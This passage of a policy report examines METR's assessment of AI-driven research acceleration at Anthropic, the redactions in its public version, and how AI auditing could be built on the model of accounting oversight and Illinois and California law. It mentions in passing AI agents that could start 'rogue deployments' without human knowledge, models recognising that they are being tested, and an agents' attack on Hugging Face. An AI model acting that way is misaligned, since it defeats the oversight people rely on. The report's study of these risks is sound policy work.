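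An incident proves that a particular failure can happen, a possibility that 300 clean test runs can't rule out. It doesn't show how common the failure is. To estimate that, an investigator would need to know how many similar runs didn't have the failure, and whether anyone examined those runs closely enough to notice it.

### The assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's largest inside assessment so far appeared on 5 November 2026. In it, METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from the company's use of AI in its own research, and whether anything was likely to slow progress in the following 12 months. A speed-up driven by AI would matter for safety because each new model could help build the next one sooner, leaving less time for checks in between.

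The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. Passages of METR's report quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, list the data METR received, including test scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, in what METR described as a small number of cases. Two of Anthropic's leading researchers on the subject met METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis. This helped METR understand the data, but it also meant that METR depended on the company's experts to interpret some of the evidence.

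#### The estimate and its intervals

For its main measurement, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This interval accounts for statistical noise but assumes that METR's method was sound. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent speed-up was an error in the starting point.

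Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That wider range reflects the researchers' judgement about all the evidence, not only the index, and quoting "twice as fast" without it overstates METR's conclusion. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the METR team.

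The restriction to well-specified tasks is just as important. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers work that is easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also said that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. But further automation of research could make the estimate too low for the months ahead.

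#### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI.) METR guessed that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for around 80 percent of the current speed-up. It called this estimate very uncertain and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

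In interviews, staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. This is a smaller role than "self-improvement" suggests, though staff saw early signs that it might change soon.

Informal polls on Slack produced much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do, because work can still wait for computing power, experimental results or decisions. Auditors relying on the polls alone might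 have reported a speed-up several times larger than the one in the test scores.

METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would hold Anthropic back over the next year. It said its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This makes the finding one of the least secure in the report, though it also has the most alarming implications.

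#### Anthropic's own threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic set a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's framework defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic plans to take specific steps before progress reaches that rate to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development.

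In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but admitted that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public wording was defensible but omitted how close to 2 Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

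In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the larger assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. A reviewer who saw only the public version could not have made that criticism.

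Cotra goes further and believes that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report. Anthropic itself said, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. One reason for caution is that METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow, while the threshold is twice the fastest sustained earlier rate. Progress could therefore be twice as fast as in METR's baseline period and still fall short of the threshold.

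#### The redactions and Anthropic's defence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it said the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

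Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions the same day. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that concerned METR. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

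His argument has some force, because a list of the methods that sped up research at one company would be valuable to every competitor. But readers need much the same information to judge the 80 percent figure, and Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, also had an ordinary commercial reason to keep it secret. Anthropic's own analysis won't settle the matter, because Anthropic is the company being assessed. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the methods. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. That would give it to people with legal powers, but they might not be able to evaluate it.

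### What an audit report must state

A reader who can't see the evidence needs to know exactly what the auditor looked at and how the conclusion follows from it. The table applies this, with invented details, to the earlier claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen.

| The report states | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim and the criteria | "Novices with the model get no further than novices with the internet," judged by the company's framework of 1 March |
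| The model, safeguards and dates | The version on sale from 10 April, tested with and without filters, 12–30 April |
| Access requested, granted and refused | Complete red-team logs and model weights; no access to training data |
| The tests and the scoring | 300 independent red-team attempts with filters on and no successes; upper bound about 1 percent; partial help counted as success |
| Signs that the model recognised the tests | Written suspicion in 40 runs; unwritten suspicion unknown |
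| How the auditor chose interviewees | Four people, three of them picked by the company |
| Evidence accepted on trust | A manager's statement that the company had run no other novice trials |
| Redactions and their effect | Two passages on biology removed at the company's request; neither changes the conclusion |
| The conclusion and its limits | The evidence supports "little added help" for this version, but not "cannot help" |

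The auditor should also disclose who paid for the work, any conflicts of interest and any disagreement within the team. If the result depends on a choice such as how to score cheating, the report should give the alternatives. It should also explain what kind of range it gives, since METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 was a statistical interval and its range of 1.3 to 3 was a judgement. The stated level of assurance should match the evidence the auditor checked for itself.

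Auditors need to word their conclusions carefully, because "we found no evidence of sabotage" could follow a thorough search or no search at all. An auditor can conclude that a company has not shown the risk to be low by finding flaws in its argument, but needs separate evidence to conclude that the risk is high. METR made this distinction in its reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research. In May it found the company's argument inadequate, and in November it agreed that the risk had been low but doubted that the models were still below the threshold.

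Finally, auditors need to state how long their conclusion lasts and what would overturn it. METR's 2025 review extended its finding to later models only if they fell within limits that Anthropic's report had set in advance. An auditor of the pathogen claim could likewise state that the conclusion lapses if the company retrains the model, loosens a filter or learns of a novice who got further than those in the trial.

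## What an evaluation organisation needs to become an auditor

METR's November reports on Anthropic contain much of what an audit report should state. METR judged the company's argument against a written threshold, partly disagreed with the argument, and described the redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions. Most of what METR still lacks is the rules and institutions that surround an established auditor. The table compares METR with an accounting firm that audits listed American companies.

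| What the accounting firm has | METR in late 2026 | Who could close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed criteria: accounting standards that every client must follow | Mostly its own questions, and sometimes a company's own threshold | A legislature or standards body |
| A secured right of access: a listed company must have an auditor and open its books | Access by agreement with each developer | A legislature |
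| A duty to report bad findings | A right to publish at Anthropic, subject to redactions | METR in part; a legislature for reports to a regulator |
| Quality control inside the firm, with outside inspection | Published methods and conflict rules, but no outside inspector | METR for its own procedures; an oversight body for inspection |
| Professional discipline: an accountant can lose the licence to practise | No licence to lose | A standards body with legal backing |
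| Staff for recurring work | Around 35 employees, who also do research | METR, slowly |
| Answerability for errors, to regulators and in court | Mainly the loss of its reputation and donors | A legislature and the courts |

### The gaps METR can and cannot close

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows why criteria matter. It concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge, but could not make them highly robust. No rule sets how robust a rogue deployment would have to be for a company to fail. METR could propose a limit, but no developer would have to accept it. METR also has a conflict of interest, because it has advised developers on their safety frameworks. If it audited whether one of those frameworks was adequate, it might be judging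 its own advice.

Access and publication rights vary from one METR project to the next, even at the same company. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it could not veto the findings of METR's embedded team. Five days later, METR published a review it had agreed to on older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. They worked only from the company's internal risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication review. METR could refuse such terms in future and publish a list of all its engagements, so that readers would notice any that ended without a report.

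A right to publish is also weaker than a duty to report. An American company's financial auditor who finds a likely illegal act must raise it inside the company. If the act is serious and the directors do nothing, the auditor must make sure the securities regulator is told. METR could promise to publish every serious finding, but if a developer redacted one, no regulator would have a legal right to the full version.

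METR has made more progress on quality control. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one assessor received a job offer from Anthropic during the November study of the company, and METR's updated conflict-of-interest policy would now require an assessor in that position to step aside. METR could also copy accounting firms by requiring a senior colleague who took no part in the work to review each report, with the power to stop publication.

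According to Business Standard, METR's president, Chris Painter, says the organisation is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". The public has no way to enforce this. If METR wrongly reassured people about a model, others could criticise its report in detail, but no professional body could suspend the researchers responsible.

### Six people at every developer

Six METR employees work inside Anthropic. Placing six at each of the companies that signed the White House Accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) would take 36 people. METR had around 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire, so this would have left nobody to do research or run the organisation.

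METR may have grown since then, but its past growth was slow. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* put its staff at 20 in March 2024, so it added about 15 people in a little over two years. At that pace, it would need about five years to hire another 36. Money is a smaller problem. Business Standard reports that METR's job postings offered salaries of up to $503,000. Even at that salary, 36 people would cost about $18 million a year, or a quarter of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August.

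The result depends heavily on how long each team stays. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about half a person-year. METR's October proposal to developers covers three subjects: alignment, control of internal agents and the acceleration of AI research. The table shows what different arrangements would take if METR did all the work.

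| Arrangement | Full-time staff | Share of 35 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate teams of six at each signatory, all year | 72 | 206% |
| Six people at each signatory, all year | 36 | 103% |
| The same without Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company | 30 | 86% |
| Six people for four months a year at each signatory, like Apollo Research's team at OpenAI | 12 | 34% |
| One 11-week study of each of the three subjects a year at each signatory | 10 | 27% |

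METR could therefore manage short annual studies with its present staff, though they would take some time away from its other work. It could not keep a team at every company all year. With annual studies, months would pass between assessments. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted only days, and an assessor who arrived months later would depend on whatever records the company had kept.

All these figures are probably too low, because they assume that every employee could do the work. If two thirds could, METR would have about 23 assessors, not quite enough for teams of six at four companies. METR also can't freely move people who know one developer's secrets to a rival. Even the figure for Anthropic is uncertain. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the 11-week study was separate from the embedded evaluators, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating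 AI development amid slowdown calls*. If different people did the two jobs, METR's work at Anthropic has already needed more than six people. AI agents could take over some of the reading, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's.

### The case for METR as an auditor

The argument that METR should become an auditor starts from the need for an outsider to judge developers' safety claims, which the companies accepted when they signed the Accord. Judging claims about loss of control takes people who can design and run their own tests, because someone who only checks records could miss that a model had recognised an evaluation. METR has such people and more experience than almost anyone else. It publicly lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, three of them done without the developer's involvement. If METR turns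 the role down, developers may give it to firms that know less or that want other business from them.

Most of these premises are sound, although the last one leaves out other capable evaluators. The argument also depends on METR being able to audit companies year after year and remain as good at research. METR's output has already shifted away from model evaluation reports. By its own lists, it published nine of them in 2025, along with two reviews of developers' risk assessments or methods. In 2026, up to mid-November, it published two model evaluation reports and nine reviews, risk assessments, red-teaming exercises and incident investigations. These counts don't reflect the size of each project, and METR still measures models for its time-horizon chart without writing a full report on each. Work inside companies can also produce new methods, as the Hugging Face inquiry did. But routine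 audits would be repetitive, and researchers who check the same access logs every year have less time to develop better tests for hidden goals.

Another objection is that annual audits would be a permanent expense. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, and donors might not want to fund audits for an industry this rich. If METR charged developers, it would gradually hire people whose salaries depended on keeping those clients. A compulsory pooled fund would reduce the pressure to keep them, but none exists yet.

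The title of auditor could also reassure people more than the work justifies. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is right if "audit" means examining the whole company, though six people could audit a few narrow claims. A customer who hears that METR audited Anthropic won't know which kind of audit it was. The same phrase would cover the 11-week study and the lightweight review of a single section of a report. A stated level of assurance would help careful readers, but newspapers would probably leave it out of their headlines.

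In its early years, METR feared that people would think it officially oversaw the leading companies and would raise the alarm about anything dangerous. It also didn't want to discourage others from entering the field. In 2024 Barnes told TIME that plans to test models for danger might rely on tests that did not yet exist. At the time, METR considered companies' reluctance to grant access a bigger obstacle than its own capacity. At Anthropic, at least, the shortage of staff may now be the bigger obstacle.

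METR's role has changed more than the way METR describes it. In November 2025 METR set a goal of producing "regular, comprehensive assessments" of loss-of-control risk across the industry. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. METR also supports periodic third-party assessment as a general practice. Yet it still describes its model evaluations partly as a way to "pilot third-party evaluator arrangements". METR is right not to call itself an auditor while it has neither agreed criteria nor a secure right of access, but recurring assessments will make it harder for the public to tell its work from an audit.

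### Government institutes

Governments could do some of this work themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) don't depend on developers' fees, and they can work with classified information about weapons, which a charity usually can't. They have tested models mainly by agreement with the companies, so they too have lacked a general right of entry. A legislature would probably find it easier to give such a right to a public body than to METR, because public bodies already answer to ministers, courts and legislators.

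That political control is also a drawback, because an election can change an institute's priorities whatever its staff think of the risks. In 2025 the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI and gave more weight to competitiveness and national security. Brundage and colleagues' concerns also apply here. They worry about governments that regulate, promote and audit the same industry, and they doubt that most governments can recruit enough specialists. But private evaluators are short of specialists too, so the recruitment problem is a weaker reason to prefer them than it first appears.

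### Accenture and the accounting firms

Large consulting and accounting firms can supply more people than METR can. They know how to keep proper files, run the same review at many clients and test whether staff follow a procedure. Much of an AI audit is this kind of work, such as checking access logs, approvals and incident records. Few of these firms have shown that they can find a dangerous tendency in a model, though they can hire specialists or buy a specialist company, as Accenture did with Faculty.

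Their other business is the main difficulty. Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the condition on other business in the evaluators' open letter of September. A harsh report could cost Accenture much more than its evaluation fee, though Faculty's staff may do excellent work and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work, which would avoid this conflict of interest.

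### Specialists and a division of labour

Specialist organisations such as SecureBio and Apollo Research offer more depth in a single field, but neither could examine a whole frontier company alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise. Somebody in a consortium must still take responsibility for the overall conclusion, or each member may assume that another has checked a difficult point.

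Alternatively, METR could design methods and let others apply them, as it suggested in its early years. Its 35 people could then influence many more audits than they could carry out themselves. METR has already released Hawk, an open-source platform for running evaluations of AI agents at scale, which builds on the open-source framework Inspect AI. It also partners with the British institute.

Some methods transfer better than others. An accounting firm could follow METR's instructions for checking whether the model under test is the one customers use, but it would struggle to decide whether an odd passage in an agent's reasoning reveals a plan, a joke or a misunderstanding. A published method also gives developers something to train for, and it may be out of date within a year. METR would therefore need to keep doing some investigations inside AI companies to learn where its methods fail.

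The most workable arrangement seems to be for large firms to check records and controls, for specialists to test the models, and for METR to develop methods and take on a few of the hardest questions. Government institutes could handle classified evidence and repeat a sample of the tests. This would require fewer METR staff than placing a permanent team at every developer. Someone would also have to check the auditors, because no customer could tell whether a firm had applied METR's method properly.

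### How the United States inspects its accounting auditors

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron's collapse. The board is a nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for most of its work. By law, only two of its five members may be or have been certified public accountants. An accounting firm must register with the board before auditing a company listed in the United States.

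The board inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors pick some of the firm's audits, mostly ones where mistakes seem likely, and concentrate on the difficult parts, such as an estimate of how many loans will go unpaid. They read the working papers, in which the auditor recorded what it tested and found, and question the people who did the work. They check whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion it signed. An audit can fail this test even if the client's accounts were correct.

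Inspectors also look at how the firm manages itself, including how it pays partners, tracks their investments and responds to earlier mistakes. The board then publishes a report that describes significant failings without naming the clients. It publishes its criticisms of the firm's quality control only if the firm has not dealt with them within 12 months. For serious violations, it can fine a firm, bar an individual from auditing or revoke the firm's registration.

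In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used stolen lists of planned inspections to revise old audit files before the inspectors saw them. Some of those involved had moved to KPMG from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which carries out the inspections. An AI inspectorate would recruit from an even smaller pool, so it would need strict rules from the start on staff moving between it and the firms it inspects.

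### What an AI inspectorate would check

Inspectors of an AI audit could start with the conclusion and trace each statement in it back to the evidence. For the earlier claim about novices and pathogens, they could rescore a sample of the 300 red-team attempts, confirm which version of the model the auditor tested and look for results left out of the report. They could also interview the audit team in private about disagreements and ask whether anyone was seeking a job at the developer.

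Comparing drafts would be especially useful because developers usually read a report before publication. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's feedback led to minor wording changes, some clarification and a better method. An inspector with the drafts could check this, and one who also had the unredacted text could judge whether the redactions had hidden a serious finding.

The working papers of an AI audit may never leave the developer's premises, as was the case in last summer's pilot at OpenAI. Inspectors of the auditor's work would therefore need a right to enter those premises, and the developer would have to preserve the tested model and its logs. Otherwise, inspectors could check little more than the published report. Even with full access, they could establish only that the auditor had good grounds for its conclusion, not that the model was safe.

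### AVERI's proposals

The most detailed plan for such a body comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by Miles Brundage, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI. In the January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, which AVERI led, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that is modelled on the PCAOB and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Government would have final approval of its standards, giving it public authority, while its nonprofit form should let it change those standards as quickly as the industry changes.

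The paper also calls for an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. SecureBio, for example, might qualify to audit biological risks without showing that it can audit a company's computer security. Evaluators would set up the programme, so it could start before a legislature acts. But the evaluators would also decide who may compete with them, and they could set requirements that suit their own methods. Developers shouldn't control the programme either, but users of audits, such as insurers and public agencies, could hold some of the seats on its governing body.

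Losing accreditation will hurt an auditor only if someone requires auditors to have it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to require frontier audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, and to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. They also propose safe harbours, which would protect auditors from some liability if they act in good faith and follow established practice. California has gone beyond a voluntary scheme by passing a law under which the state will designate auditors.

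The paper also proposes that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of how good existing audits and auditors are, and publish the results. This would not require a law. METR could volunteer its November assessment of Anthropic for such a study if Anthropic agreed to show the reviewers the redacted evidence. AVERI would be an awkward choice of reviewer, because three METR employees helped write its paper.

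## What United States law requires of audits and auditors

Accreditation matters little unless somebody has to hire an accredited auditor, and American law has only begun to create that demand. Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California has passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to use one. Other laws in California and New York require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but don't require anyone outside the company to check what they write. A bill in Congress would require audits nationally and override much of the state law.

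### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 is the first law in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Both parties supported it, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

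Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit duty to developers that meet two tests. The developer must have trained a model, or started to, with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that number. The developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with very little revenue would therefore be exempt from the audit even if it trained an enormous model.

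The act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The earlier claim about novices and pathogens clearly concerns such a risk. Discrimination and emotional dependence fall outside the act.

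### What the Illinois auditor tests

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects. The framework must explain, for example, how the company sets its risk thresholds, secures unreleased model weights, uses outside evaluators and handles the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and review the framework every year.

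This is what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review. The act requires the developer to describe its thresholds but doesn't set any, so the auditor has to accept even very lenient ones. The auditor must recommend improvements to the developer's compliance procedures, but has no duty to say whether the framework would keep people safe.

Section 10 also bars a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This could widen the auditor's job, because the auditor has to compare what the company tells the public with what its staff know. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out how close the company thought it was to its own threshold for faster research. An Illinois auditor might have had to decide whether that omission was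 misleading, whether it mattered to catastrophic risk and whether it was reasonable.

The act limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the act's obligations in general. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section. An auditor could therefore examine a company's plan for handling incidents without checking whether the company reported the last one to the state, unless the company committed to such reports in its own framework.

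The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. A reader needs many of these items to judge an audit, but the act doesn't require the report to state a level of assurance or list the access the developer refused.

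### Who may carry out the audit

Illinois has no licence or register for AI auditors. The developer picks the auditor, who must show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring a few specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but there are no agreed standards for judging whether a model might evade its developer's control. An auditor will have to borrow general rules on evidence and documentation and choose its own technical tests.

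Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would certainly count, but a large consulting contract might not, which would matter for a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The act has no cooling-off period for staff who move between developers and auditors, and no limit on how many years an auditor can keep the same client. A developer could also replace a strict auditor with a milder one every year, which would give auditors the same incentive to be lenient that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits.

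### Access, publication and penalties

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. METR has no such secured right of access. But the act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes models, but would have more trouble arguing that it includes access to staff. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking, which could leave the auditor with few working papers to support the report if someone later challenges it.

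Employees who want to help the auditor also lack clear protection. The act bars a developer from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor. Other Illinois law may protect some of these employees, but after the autumn's dismissals at OpenAI, few would want to rely on it without legal advice.

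Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, and send the copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general, who enforces the act, can ask to see the report, but the developer may make the same redactions, so the attorney general has no automatic right under the act to read the full audit. The act also gives the auditor no express right to comment publicly on redactions, so METR's contract with Anthropic is stronger in this respect.

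A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring the case. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit would cost about the same amount, so the first penalty alone would give a company little financial reason to get the audit. A lawsuit by the state would probably do more harm than the penalty, especially to a company that sells to banks, hospitals or governments.

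The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. From that date the developer must retain an auditor every year, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### Whether METR's work would count

METR has a good case for qualifying as an Illinois auditor, although its free use of models would raise a question about financial interest. But none of its published assessments would satisfy the audit duty. Its November study of Anthropic closely examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An Illinois audit must cover all of Section 10, including weight security, publication deadlines and the authority of senior staff. METR would also need to assess internal controls in detail and have a lead auditor sign the result. Anthropic's standing limits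 on what it shares could also be an obstacle. Its agreement with METR's embedded team excludes information about model architecture from the start, but an Illinois auditor is entitled to any material the audit reasonably needs.

METR's current work fits better under another part of Section 10. A developer's framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and how well its safeguards work, and its report on each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. METR's studies could count as such assessments, and an auditor could then check that the company used them as promised. METR should avoid doing both for the same developer, because it would be auditing the use of its own work.

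### California designates auditors but requires no audits

California's SB 813 was introduced in February 2025 and changed a great deal before becoming law on 9 September 2026. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe an early version in which the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models as safe, and developers with certified models would have gained an advantage in court. A later version would have set up a state commission on AI safety, but the final law includes neither the commission nor the certification scheme.

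The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write application rules and criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. An IVO is an AI auditor that the state recognises as having shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing how to assess them. Applicants must present their qualifications and proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and are operationally and managerially independent of the company they assess. IVOs can charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the result.

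The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking account of failings such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity. This gives California the beginnings of the professional discipline that AI auditors lack. But the law doesn't give the agency an inspection programme like the American accounting board's, and an IVO's annual report to the state covers its methods, funding and governance but not its findings about developers.

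SB 813 expressly doesn't require developers to engage an IVO or undergo an audit. Designation doesn't give an IVO the right to enter a developer's offices or see its records. The practical value of the designation will therefore depend on whether customers, insurers or other states ask for it. An audit can also carry some weight in a lawsuit against a developer, which gives developers a reason to commission one.

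The law's definition of an audit narrowed as the bill moved through the legislature. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version covered both checking compliance with state law and assessing a model against an "advanced safety standard". The final text covers audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That definition would probably exclude much of METR's research on dangerous abilities but include a check on whether Anthropic follows the framework that California requires it to publish.

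SB 813 leaves METR's position unclear. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts compliance audits for others, but it also provides that an IVO need not conduct such audits to register. On a generous reading, METR could seek designation for its expertise in assessing risk and leave the compliance work to an accounting firm.

AB 1405, the companion law to SB 813, regulates auditors whether or not they want designation. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it under auditor registration and shows that it became law on the same day as SB 813. Like SB 813, it doesn't require developers to have an audit. Its registration and independence rules start in 2029, a year after the Illinois audit duty, so the first Illinois audits may take place before California has registered any auditors. Illinois doesn't require its auditors to register in California.

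A California expert group was also due to report in November 2026 under Executive Order N-9-26. SB 813 doesn't require the agency to adopt the group's advice. It does require the agency to convene its own working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are practical, but they will also help set criteria for the auditors who may examine their employers.

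### What the disclosure laws leave unchecked

California and New York regulate large frontier developers, but neither state requires an independent audit. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires these developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. Both acts also require reports on new models and critical safety incidents. According to Levi and colleagues, developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

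Sources differ on how closely New York's thresholds match those of the other states. Levi and colleagues write that the New York law covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing and sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 victims, not 50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which refers to New York's RAISE Act as amended, reports that the Illinois law closely tracks the thresholds of both other states. The higher New York figures may come from the law before its amendment.

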